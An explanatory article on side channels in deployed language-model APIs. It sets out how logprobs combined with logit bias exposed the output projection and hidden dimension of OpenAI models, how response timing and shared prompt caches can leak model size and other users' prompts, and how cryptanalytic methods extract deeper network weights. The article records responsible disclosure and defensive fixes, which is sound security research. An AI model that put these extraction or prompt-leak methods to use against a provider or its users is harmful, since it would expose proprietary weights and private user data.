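# Side channels in deployed model APIs: what they have revealed about weights, architecture, prompts and training data

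## What is a side channel in a model API, and what can it leak?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends text over the internet, and the company's machines run the model and send back an answer. The company keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the training data and most details of the design private.

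A side channel is a signal that reveals a secret the service was not meant to disclose. A model API produces several signals besides its text. It may return probabilities, it takes a measurable time to reply, and it refuses some requests. Each of these can leak information. Most side channels are by-products of the ordinary steps a hosted model takes to turn a prompt into an answer.

### One request, from text to answer

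Suppose a customer sends the words "The capital of France is". The service splits them into tokens, the units of text a model takes in and produces, which are often words or parts of words. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between tokens (a step called attention) and transforms the result. The number of layers is the model's depth. The stack produces an internal vector for each token, and the length of that vector is the hidden dimension. The parameter count is the total number of weights in the model.

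The last weight matrix, the output projection **W**, turns the internal vector **h** into a vector of logits, **z** = **Wh**, with one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. **z** is much longer than **h**. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists hidden dimensions (the length of **h**) of 4,096 to 8,192 for LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released openly, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000.

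A function called softmax then converts logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "a" and "Lyon", with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 2 the distribution is flatter, with "Paris" at 51% and "Lyon" at 19%. The service draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

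Two API features let customers observe or adjust this last stage. A logprob is the logarithm of a token's probability (about −0.41 for "Paris" at temperature 1), and some services return it with the text. Logit bias lets a customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens before softmax, for example to keep a word out of the answer.

Response time can also leak information. *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025), a history of how engineers serve these models, divides the work into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every token and layer. In decode, it produces the answer token by token, reading those stored results at each step. The delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer is called the time to first token. For long prompts, prefill accounts for most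 of this delay, according to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), which measured one such serving system. A bigger model has more arithmetic to do in prefill, so the delay carries some information about the model's size, though network delays and other work on the servers add noise.

Prefill takes a lot of computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. Many prompts begin the same way, since an operator who builds a product on a model usually places the same system prompt, a block of instructions that users mostly do not see, before every user's text. Providers can store prefill results in a prompt cache and reuse them when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) gives system prompts as a standard example of what providers cache. Reuse saves money and makes the first token arrive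 sooner.

Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to infer a model's size from its speed. In these models, many layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more weights than it uses on any one token.

### What providers keep back

The weights are the most valuable secret, because whoever has them can run the model without the company. Hidden dimension, depth and parameter count are much smaller secrets, but a competitor could still use them. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that together they determine what a model costs to run, how much memory it needs and how capable it is.

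Companies have given two reasons for not disclosing details of their models: competition, since the models are expensive to train, and safety, partly because attackers do better against a model they know more about. Carlini and colleagues trace both reasons to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. It is hard to tell from outside how much each one influences the companies' decisions.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure and found them most opaque about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the index changed many of its indicators and added companies. Companies may also be keeping quiet about training data because of lawsuits. The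 index notes that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

System prompts are secret less often. Companies get credit in the index for publishing the default system prompt of at least one product. Operators who build on someone else's model may still see their own prompts as part of what they sell.

Finally, a side channel can leak other users' prompts, which contain the customers' secrets rather than the provider's. People tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their marriages, and keeping this private is a more basic duty for a provider than guarding its trade secrets.

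### How far the term stretches

The term "side channel" comes from cryptography. *Side-Channel Attack*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, describes information leaking from a physical cryptosystem through timing, power consumption, or electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. A chip can leak the key in these ways even if the cipher it runs is sound in theory.

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to the components around a model, such as the filters that clean its training data or block some of its outputs. By their definition, a privacy side channel exists when an attacker who probes these components learns significantly more about the training data or other people's queries than they could from the model alone. These channels need no physical signal. As a precedent, the paper cites error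 messages from the system around a cipher, which cryptographers have long known can make a secure cipher insecure by revealing which inputs failed.

Logprobs don't fit neatly under either definition, because they are a documented product feature that customers are meant to read. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *GenerationConfig* recommends them for judging a model's confidence and for debugging. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) showed developers how to obtain the logprob of each output token along with those of up to five likely alternatives. OpenAI also still documents logit bias, on a scale from −100 to 100, for the models that support it. Carlini and colleagues call their work "model stealing", and their analysis excludes timing side channels by assuming that the API leaks nothing beyond the answer it returns.

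Logprobs and timing are still worth treating together, because both can reveal more than the provider meant to sell. A logprob is meant to tell a customer how likely one token was, but a large collection of them also carries traces of the matrix that produced them. As with the error message, the provider intended to share the output but not what can be inferred from it. Both signals also reach the same customer and bear on the same secrets, so a provider that considered only one would misjudge its exposure. Ellis and colleagues, for example, estimate hidden dimension from logprobs, then use that estimate together with the time to first token to estimate depth and parameter count.

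The difference matters for defence. A company can quickly remove a logprob field from its API, though this inconveniences customers who use it. It can't remove response time in the same way, because every answer takes some time to produce.

### Four observers

What a side channel can leak depends on the observer's access to the system. An early paper, *Quantifying (Hyper) Parameter Leakage in Machine Learning* (2019), distinguished attackers who could only query a model remotely from those who had physical access to the hardware, with or without remote query access. Shared caches and streamed answers have since created two intermediate levels of access.

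**An ordinary customer** sends prompts and sees what the API returns and when. This is the least privileged position and by far the most common, open to anyone who can pay. Carlini and colleagues extracted the output projection of two OpenAI models with only this access. Ellis and colleagues assume even less access, with a customer who sees only the logprob of the token the service chose.

**A customer who shares a cache with others** can learn about those people as well as about the model. If the service reuses stored results across accounts, a prompt that begins the same way as another customer's recent prompt gets its first token sooner, which reveals the match. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in deployed models, reports that attackers can learn the beginnings of other users' prompts this way and sometimes reconstruct whole prompts. These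 attacks work only if the provider shares its cache between customers, and researchers have audited commercial APIs to find out whether they do.

**Someone watching encrypted traffic** doesn't need an account. Encryption hides the content of a message but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it, and chatbots usually stream their answers in small pieces as the model produces them. *Whisper Leak* (2025) trains classifiers on packet sizes and timings to tell whether a conversation is about a chosen sensitive topic. The observers it considers are an internet provider, a government agency or a stranger on the café Wi-Fi. They threaten the user's privacy but not the secrecy of the provider's weights.

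**Someone on the same hardware** runs a program on the machine that runs the model. This observer can watch the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories unrelated to prompt caches. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) describes an attack in which one tenant of a cloud server inferred the architecture of another tenant's neural network from their shared memory. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 result in which an observer on the same server recovered the sizes of all the hidden layers. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) used cache traces to reconstruct the text that a locally run model was generating.

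The hardware position yields the finest detail, but it is the hardest to reach, and its results often don't apply to other setups. *Detokenization Leaks* notes that earlier attacks of this type worked only under particular conditions. One leak, for example, disappears when the whole model fits in the graphics processor's memory. These studies concern shared clouds and local machines, whereas a customer of a frontier company's API can't normally run code on the same hardware as the model.

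The table sets the main signals against the secrets that researchers have drawn from them.

| Signal | Who can read it | Secrets exposed | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs combined with logit bias | Ordinary customer | Hidden dimension; output projection, up to a mathematical ambiguity | Carlini and colleagues |
| Logprob of the chosen token only | Ordinary customer | Estimate of hidden dimension | Ellis and colleagues |
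| Time to first token, with the estimate above | Ordinary customer | Estimates of depth and parameter count | Ellis and colleagues |
| Faster replies from a shared prompt cache | Customer sharing the cache | Other users' prompts, in part or whole | Du and colleagues |
| Filters that block verbatim training text | Ordinary customer | Whether a text was in the training data; the date the data ends | Debenedetti and colleagues |
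| Filters that compare queries across users | Ordinary customer | Other users' queries | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Size and timing of encrypted packets | Network observer | Topic of a conversation | *Whisper Leak* |
| Processor caches | Program on the same hardware | Text of a local model's answers | *Detokenization Leaks* |

The evidence behind these rows varies in strength. OpenAI confirmed the dimensions that Carlini and colleagues recovered from its commercial models. Ellis and colleagues tested their method on 32 open-source models. The true dimensions of those models are public, so the error can be measured, but it is an inference that the method would also work on a commercial service. Debenedetti and colleagues worked partly on GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, and partly on systems they built themselves. None of the work in these rows recovered the complete weights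 of a commercial language model.

### Copying a model, and simply asking it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It also extracts value through an API, and people often confuse it with stealing weights. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) explained that an outsider can perfectly reconstruct a simple model, such as a decision tree, from its answers, but has to train a "student" on pairs of inputs and outputs to copy a neural network. The student has its own weights and can differ from the original in depth and hidden dimension, so distillation may reproduce much of a model's skill without revealing anything about its construction.

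Carlini and colleagues distinguish between attackers who want accuracy and attackers who want fidelity. The first want a copy that performs as well as the original on some range of tasks, while the second want one that computes the same function on every input. Distillation mostly serves accuracy. Their own attack aims for fidelity, though it reaches only one layer. They leave open whether such attacks threaten developers any more than distillation already does. That doubt is reasonable for the whole field, since a competitor who wants a good model cheaply may have little use for the exact width of someone else's.

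Even more simply, a user can ask a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, or prompt a model until it recites some of its training data. If this works, the secret appears in the text of the answer, and the leak comes from what the model learned to say rather than from the system around it. In their survey, Du and colleagues therefore treat training data extraction and prompt stealing separately from side channels. The answer may also be false, since a model can invent a plausible system prompt.

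The distinction matters in practice because a side channel can succeed where questioning the model fails. One common test of leakage is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. Du and colleagues report that, under rigorous conditions, existing methods do no better than guessing on the huge body of text used for a model's main training. Debenedetti and colleagues achieved nearly perfect membership inference against systems with a filter that blocked verbatim training text, because the blocking revealed which texts were in the training data.

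Some methods fall between the categories. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 technique by Li that estimates a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it gets right, on the reasoning that a model needs more weights to store more facts. The technique uses only questions and answers, so it isn't a side channel by a strict definition. But none of the questions ask about the model's size, and the technique works even if the model can't report it. For a company trying to keep its parameter count secret, this is still a leak, and removing logprobs from the API doesn't stop it.

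## How did token probabilities and logit bias expose a model's last layer?

In March 2024 two research groups independently showed that a commercial model's answers reveal usable information about its last weight matrix. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, worked backwards from the output, whereas earlier attempts to steal models had started at the input layer. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, reported their findings in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Both papers use the same linear algebra, which is easy to check by hand in a small case.

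In a 2025 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, Carlini explained why some leak was likely. Cryptographers have spent decades designing ciphers whose outputs reveal nothing about the key. A language model also combines an input with secret numbers and returns an output, but nobody designed it to hide those numbers, so it would be very surprising if it did. We can't tell from this argument what leaks or how much, but the two papers found a specific leak and measured it.

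### Why the answers fill so little space

The output projection **W** turns the internal vector **h** into the logits, **z** = **Wh**. Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose three prompts produce these internal vectors, and therefore these logits:

| Prompt | Internal vector | Logits of the four tokens |
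|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| Third | (4, 3) | (4, 3, 7, 1) |

The third set of logits is the sum of the first two because the third internal vector is the sum of the first two and multiplication by **W** preserves sums. An observer can notice this pattern in the logits without knowing **W** or any internal vector.

The same pattern holds for every other prompt. The third score always equals the first plus the second, and the fourth always equals the first minus the second. The model can't produce the scores (1, 2, 3, 0), for example, because the fourth would have to be -1. Only two of the four scores can vary freely, so all the answers lie on a two-dimensional plane in four-dimensional space. The dimension of that plane is the model's hidden dimension.

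The general statement is just as short. Put *n* answers side by side as the columns of a matrix **Q**, and the matching internal vectors side by side as the columns of **H**. With *h* now standing for the hidden dimension,

$$Q = WH, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h.$$

The rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. In the toy model it never exceeds 2, however many answers the observer collects. Carlini and colleagues prove that the rank equals *h* exactly if the internal vectors point in enough different directions to fill their own space and the columns of **W** are independent of each other. A model that failed either condition would leave part of its width unused. They found that all the larger models they tested met both.

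The same limit applies to real models. Each answer from the smallest LLaMA model contains 32,000 scores, but only the first 4,096 answers can each add something new, and every later one has to be a combination of those.

Researchers had known about this limit for years as the "softmax bottleneck", which goes back to a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues. They treated it as a weakness in what a model can express, since a narrow internal vector can't represent every possible distribution over the next token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) restates the limit on rank and argues that the bottleneck also distorts the signals a model learns from during training. The two papers of March 2024 used the same limit to learn about a model from outside, and *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) credits both with showing that an API can expose it.

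Unlike the toy example, real APIs return logprobs rather than logits. This makes little difference, because within one answer every logprob equals the token's logit minus the same number, so the differences between tokens stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues prove that the probabilities are also restricted to a low-dimensional set.

Rounding is the other complication, because computers store numbers with limited precision and a real answer is therefore never an exact combination of earlier ones. Both groups therefore looked at singular values, which measure how strongly a set of answers varies along each independent direction. These drop sharply from the large values of genuine directions to the tiny ones caused by rounding errors. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of large singular values rose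 with the number of answers and stopped at 2,048.

### Why the matrix comes out in unknown coordinates

With enough of these answers, an observer can also work out exactly which subspace **W**'s columns span, because each answer is a weighted sum of those columns. But the observer can't tell what the columns themselves are, because many different sets of columns span the same subspace.

In the toy case, a different model could have this output projection:

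$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If its internal vectors for the three prompts are (−1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 3), it gives the same logits as before, down to the last digit. Nobody who sees only the answers can tell which of the two models produced them. For any invertible *h* × *h* matrix **G**,

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h),$$

so **WG** fits the answers as well as **W** does, provided the rest of the model adjusts to match.

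Carlini and colleagues prove that, in common transformer architectures, the rest of the model can be adjusted to compensate for a different output projection. They show how to build two sets of weights that have different output projections but return identical answers to every prompt, so no number of queries can determine which set is the real one.

The change of coordinates preserves the linear relations between tokens, so an observer who holds **W′** knows them. In both toy matrices, for example, the third token's row is the sum of the first two rows, and the fourth is their difference. The change doesn't preserve lengths or angles. The first two rows are at right angles in **W** but not in **W′**. The observer also can't just substitute **W′** for **W** in the original model, because the other layers produce internal vectors in the original coordinates.

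The missing information is the *h*² entries of **G**. For the smallest LLaMA model, **G** has about 17 million entries, roughly an eighth as many as **W**, which has about 131 million.

In theory an observer could halve the remaining uncertainty about the coordinates. Just before the output projection, most models normalise the internal vector, rescaling it so that all such vectors lie roughly on a sphere around the origin. The logits then lie on a stretched sphere, an ellipsoid, within the sheet of possible logits. Someone who knew the ellipsoid's exact shape would be uncertain only about a rotation or reflection. Carlini and colleagues worked out this result but had no efficient way to use it on models of realistic width. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) later studied the ellipsoid as a way of identifying which model produced an output, and found it extremely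 difficult to extract from a protected API.

### What logit bias added

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for at most the five most likely tokens, far too few to measure a space with thousands of dimensions.

Logit bias let customers influence which tokens the service reported on, and so learn scores that it would otherwise never have shown them. Token probabilities and logit bias each looked harmless alone, so a company reviewing them separately would have had little reason to worry.

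Carlini said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that OpenAI offered logit bias because it built its API when GPT-3 was a research toy. A researcher asking the model yes-or-no questions might find that it answered yes 60% of the time, and use logit bias to even out the odds. Carlini thought few people still used the feature by the time of the attack, but it was still available. It is hard to check from outside how many people used it, and the paper lists several research uses, such as forcing a model to keep to a required format.

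### Six open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on models whose weights are public, where they could compare the result with the truth.

| Model | Nominal hidden dimension | Recovered dimension | Error in the recovered matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
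| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

The last column is a root-mean-square error, a typical difference between a recovered weight and the real one. To calculate it, the researchers first used the real weights to find the best-fitting **G**, which an outsider could not do. The errors are small enough to show that the method recovered the matrix closely. A randomly initialised matrix differs from the real weights by about 0.02. The paper describes its errors as 100 to 500 times smaller than that, but the figures in its table give ratios of about 30 to 50 for the two GPT-2 models and about 250 to 670 for the other four.

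For GPT-2 Small, the method recovered a dimension of 757 instead of the nominal 768, so the researchers examined the model's internal vectors directly across 10,000 queries. At the model's default precision, the vectors spanned only 757 dimensions. At much higher precision they spanned all 768, but about a dozen were far weaker than the rest. The method therefore measures the width a model actually uses, which can differ from the specification but may be more informative to a competitor.

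Logits can also reveal which type of normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm subtracts the average from the internal vector, which removes one dimension, while the simpler RMSNorm doesn't. Carlini and colleagues could tell the two apart from logits alone in the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models. The test also gave the right result for Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model whose unusual combination of features might have caused an error. Knowing the type of normalisation is of little use in itself, but it shows that logits reveal more about the architecture than the size of the internal vector.

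### Five OpenAI models

The researchers then studied five models that OpenAI was serving on 1 January 2024. They chose these because they could get advance permission for no other production models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the matrix | Error in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
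| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

Ada and babbage were small GPT-3 models. Finding the dimension of ada, the smallest model, took fewer than 2 million queries and cost about as much as a cup of coffee. Each of the two gpt-3.5 models took fewer than 40 million queries.

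OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. Carlini said on the podcast that the researchers also sent OpenAI the weights they had recovered, and OpenAI confirmed they were correct. This is unusually strong evidence for a claim about a closed model, because the only party that knew the answer confirmed it. One of the paper's 13 authors worked at OpenAI, but the company had no obvious interest in overstating a leak in its own product.

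The attacks recovered the dimension of all five models but the full matrix of only two, ada and babbage. A sentence in the paper states that both attacks worked on all five, but the table marks the full extraction as not carried out for the other three, in order to protect the weights. The $2,000 and $8,000 costs for the gpt-3.5 models are projections from the smaller runs. They are plausible because the attack had already recovered these models' exact dimensions, and recovering the matrix takes more of the same data. The paper also describes the APIs for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable because they offered the necessary features, but it reports no extraction from either.

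The last layer, or output projection, holds just under 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B and about 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. Carlini and colleagues write that there seem to be "no immediate practical consequences" of learning it. They thought the result mattered because nobody had previously extracted any precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer, and because wider models are usually larger overall.

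### The size of gpt-3.5-turbo

OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the dimension of the gpt-3.5 models, which then powered ChatGPT, and they agreed. OpenAI had never confirmed the sizes of ada, babbage and babbage-002, but it had deprecated those models and saw no harm in releasing the numbers.

Finlayson and colleagues separately estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has an embedding size of about 4,096, and many people repeated the figure.

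They first tested their method on several Pythia models with dimensions from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at the model's dimension each time. Between 1 and 19 February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 answers from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo, whose singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They treat that range as an upper limit and give two reasons for choosing a lower number.

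One reason is that faulty data can only push the measurement up. A corrupted answer won't lie on the model's sheet, so it looks like an extra dimension. If 504 of the answers were corrupt, a model with a dimension of 4,096 would appear to have 4,600. Some corruption is plausible, since OpenAI's service could return slightly different numbers for the same request, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. But 504 is just the difference between 4,600 and 4,096, and the paper doesn't report how many answers were corrupted.

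The other reason is that developers traditionally choose powers of two for the hidden dimension, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the measured range. This is a weak argument, because several models have widths that are not powers of two. Some LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 or 6,656, GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and OpenAI's own babbage-002 turned out to have 1,536.

The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, and 4,096 is a reasonable guess within that limit. Carlini and colleagues can't settle the matter publicly because they withheld their figures and tested different versions of the model.

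Finlayson and colleagues also use the guessed width of 4,096 to estimate a parameter count. Most known transformers of that width, such as LLaMA 7B and Pythia-6.9B, have around 7 billion parameters, and a model with many more or many fewer would be unusually narrow or wide for its size. They therefore conclude that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had a similar number of *active* parameters, meaning those it uses on any one token, though the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts. The 7 billion figure depends on a guess about the width, a rule of thumb about proportions and an assumption about the architecture, so it deserves much less confidence than the 4,600 to 4,650 that they measured.

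Carlini and colleagues called the method an attack and concentrated on defences. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might do better not to block it, because the subspace that contains a model's outputs also lets customers check which model they are using and whether it has changed.

### From discovery to repair

Carlini and colleagues wrote in a post accompanying their paper that they had discovered the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023 they realised that it would work on the APIs of production models like ChatGPT. They had a working demonstration in November and notified the affected companies in December, starting the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow for a fix. Google changed its API at the end of that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers published later in March, and Finlayson and colleagues' paper is dated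 14 March.

In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, Carlini described asking Google's lawyers for permission, telling them that a Google employee would like to steal OpenAI's models. The lawyers would allow it only if OpenAI agreed. OpenAI agreed in writing, on condition that the researchers delete the data afterwards. They kept to this, so when they later devised the test for normalisation, they could run it on ada and babbage but no longer had the gpt-3.5 data. Carlini also said that one or two other companies, which the paper doesn't name, had been vulnerable.

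Carlini and colleagues defend their decision to publish by arguing that the weakness existed whether or not they reported it, and that anyone with bad intentions was likely to find something so simple. A second group independently found it within months, which supports their argument.

OpenAI's narrow fix stopped logit bias from changing the logprobs that the API reported, but customers could still use it to steer which token the model chose. Developers who relied on the old behaviour noticed within days. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one of them correctly describes the change and dates it to 3 March. This developer had been using the bias to make the API report logprobs for a chosen set of tokens, a legitimate use that required the same capability as the attack. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a developer points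 out that customers could by then see logprobs for the 20 most likely tokens instead of five, so OpenAI was evidently willing to show more logprobs as long as customers couldn't choose which ones.

The post gives less detail about Google's change, saying only that both companies restricted requests that combine logprobs with logit bias. Google appears to have gone further since. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a reply to J_Kvt describes the absence of logprobs from the Gemini 3 models as intended.

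The researchers said the repair made their method much more expensive but not impossible. Carlini joked on Security Cryptography Whatever, "I have killed logit bias", but OpenAI still offers the setting on some models. According to the Latent Space interview, companies had rarely made a machine-learning product less useful because of an academic attack, and Carlini thought GPT-4 would have been no different if the field of adversarial machine learning had never existed. This attack was one of the first to persuade a company to give up a working feature.

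Anthropic had nothing to fix because its API had never let customers set a logit bias. The post gives no other reason, and nothing in it suggests that Anthropic's models were built differently. They might well have had the same bottleneck, but customers couldn't see enough scores to measure it. The post doesn't include whether Anthropic left the feature out for security or just never got round to adding it.

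The models in these experiments are no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for babbage-002 and both of the gpt-3.5 models that Carlini and colleagues tested. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed 23 October 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the version used for the estimate of 4,096.

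## Could the rest of the weights be recovered in the same way?

No public work has recovered a second layer of a deployed language model, and the method of March 2024 can't do it. The layer it did reach, the output projection, holds only 0.4% of the weights in LLaMA 65B, or about 262 million numbers (8,192 × 32,000). An observer learns less than that, because the unknown change of coordinates **G** accounts for 8,192², or about 67 million, of those numbers. The answers determine about 195 million numbers and leave more than 64 billion weights unknown. The output projection's share of the weights also tends to shrink as models get wider, since doubling the width doubles its size but roughly quadruples the size of each layer beneath it.

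### Why the argument stops at the last layer

The method worked because multiplication by a matrix preserves sums. The layers below also contain nonlinear steps, which don't preserve sums. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged.

Suppose a network reduces its input to a single number *x* and then returns two scores, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). If *x* is 1, the scores are (1, 0). If *x* is −1, they are (0, 1). These outputs are linearly independent, so an observer who counted independent directions would conclude that the network has a width of 2, when its real width is 1. The scores also don't add linearly. Adding the *x* values 1 and −1 gives 0, which produces the scores (0, 0), although the two original pairs of scores add up to (1, 1).

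Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also make the remaining weights harder to recover. Because of them, the vector that enters the output projection is a sum of contributions from all the layers below. Someone who knows the last layer can work out this sum, in the unknown coordinates, but not how much each layer contributed.

In the post that accompanied their paper, Carlini and colleagues write that their attack probably couldn't be extended to the entire model, because even a single nonlinearity would break it. They leave open whether a different kind of attack could recover more of the weights.

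### Thirty years of trying to recover whole networks

Other researchers had been working on a different kind of attack for decades. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces the problem to a 1991 paper by Baum. The usual goal is an equivalent network, one that gives the same output for every input. The original weights are out of reach in any case, because reordering the neurons within a layer changes the list of weights but not the answers. (A neuron here is one unit of a layer, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function such as ReLU.)

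Tramèr and colleagues extended the problem to commercial services in 2016, showing that prediction APIs revealed enough to build close copies of several kinds of machine-learning model. Work on neural networks then concentrated on ReLU, because its nonlinearity has effects that can be detected in the output. As the input moves, the output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, and then the rate suddenly changes. The points where this happens depend on the weights, so this approach gets its information from the same nonlinearity that blocks the 2024 method.

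Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker could copy a two-layer ReLU network almost bit for bit if they could see its gradients (how fast the output changes with each input). Jagielski and colleagues then estimated the gradients from ordinary outputs, by changing the input very slightly and measuring how much the output changed. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated the task as code-breaking, with the weights as the secret key. Their copies were about a million times more precise than earlier ones and needed a hundredth as many queries. The largest network they copied had about 100,000 weights and recognised handwritten digits.

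The main weakness of the 2020 attack was that it worked poorly on deep networks. A crease shows where a neuron switches but not which side is "on", and testing every combination for a layer of 256 neurons would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Shamir, Canales-Martinez and colleagues (2023) found a way to identify the "on" sides in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each extra neuron. They demonstrated it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and more than a million weights. However, their method assumed that the attacker had already recovered each neuron's weights up to sign and scale.

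*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) showed how much that assumption matters by testing the best earlier method on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The earlier method recovered nothing beyond the third hidden layer, even when the researchers gave it all the layers before the one it was trying to recover. With the same help, the paper's new method recovered at least 93% of the effective weights (those that can influence the output) in each deeper layer.

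Collecting more data doesn't always recover the remaining weights. When Liu and colleagues doubled the number of creases they examined, coverage rose from 71% to 80% for one network but only from 74.1% to 74.8% for another. Some of the second network's weights never show up at the creases the attack examines, because the neuron at the other end of the connection is never active there.

Many classifiers return only a label, such as "dog" or "car", with no scores. In 2025 Carlini and new co-authors reported polynomial-time extraction from labels alone, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) objected in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the number of queries can grow exponentially with depth. They proposed getting some of the missing information from later layers, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026)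 applies this idea to weights that the attacker can't reach directly. Other groups have extended the label-only work to more types of network, including convolutional networks (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*) and recurrent networks (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Feedforward Networks*).

Deep layers remain hard to recover even when attackers have privileged access. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack gradients, hidden values and the true weights, but it recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network. When they switched to Leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative value through, it recovered 51 to 57.

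### Five obstacles between these networks and a language model

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why none of this work carried over to production language models. Those models take tokens as input, use activation functions other than ReLU, contain attention, normalisation and residual connections, are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered so far, and return numbers of limited precision. Research published in 2026 has weakened three of these reasons.

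The choice of activation function now offers little protection. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extended extraction to GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions common in transformers, and to several others. The attack works because these functions, though they have no sharp crease, are almost straight outside a narrow region. It can also identify which function a network uses if its owner keeps that secret.

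In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) used the curvature of the same functions to try to recover we
 directions in small transformers that classify images. They targeted one feed-forward network, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the recovered directions scored 0.92 on average for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. When the researchers replaced the original network with their completed copy, the classifier gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images, so the copy was good but far from exact. Rounding the outputs or adding noise made recovery considerably worse until the researchers adjusted their measurements to compensate.

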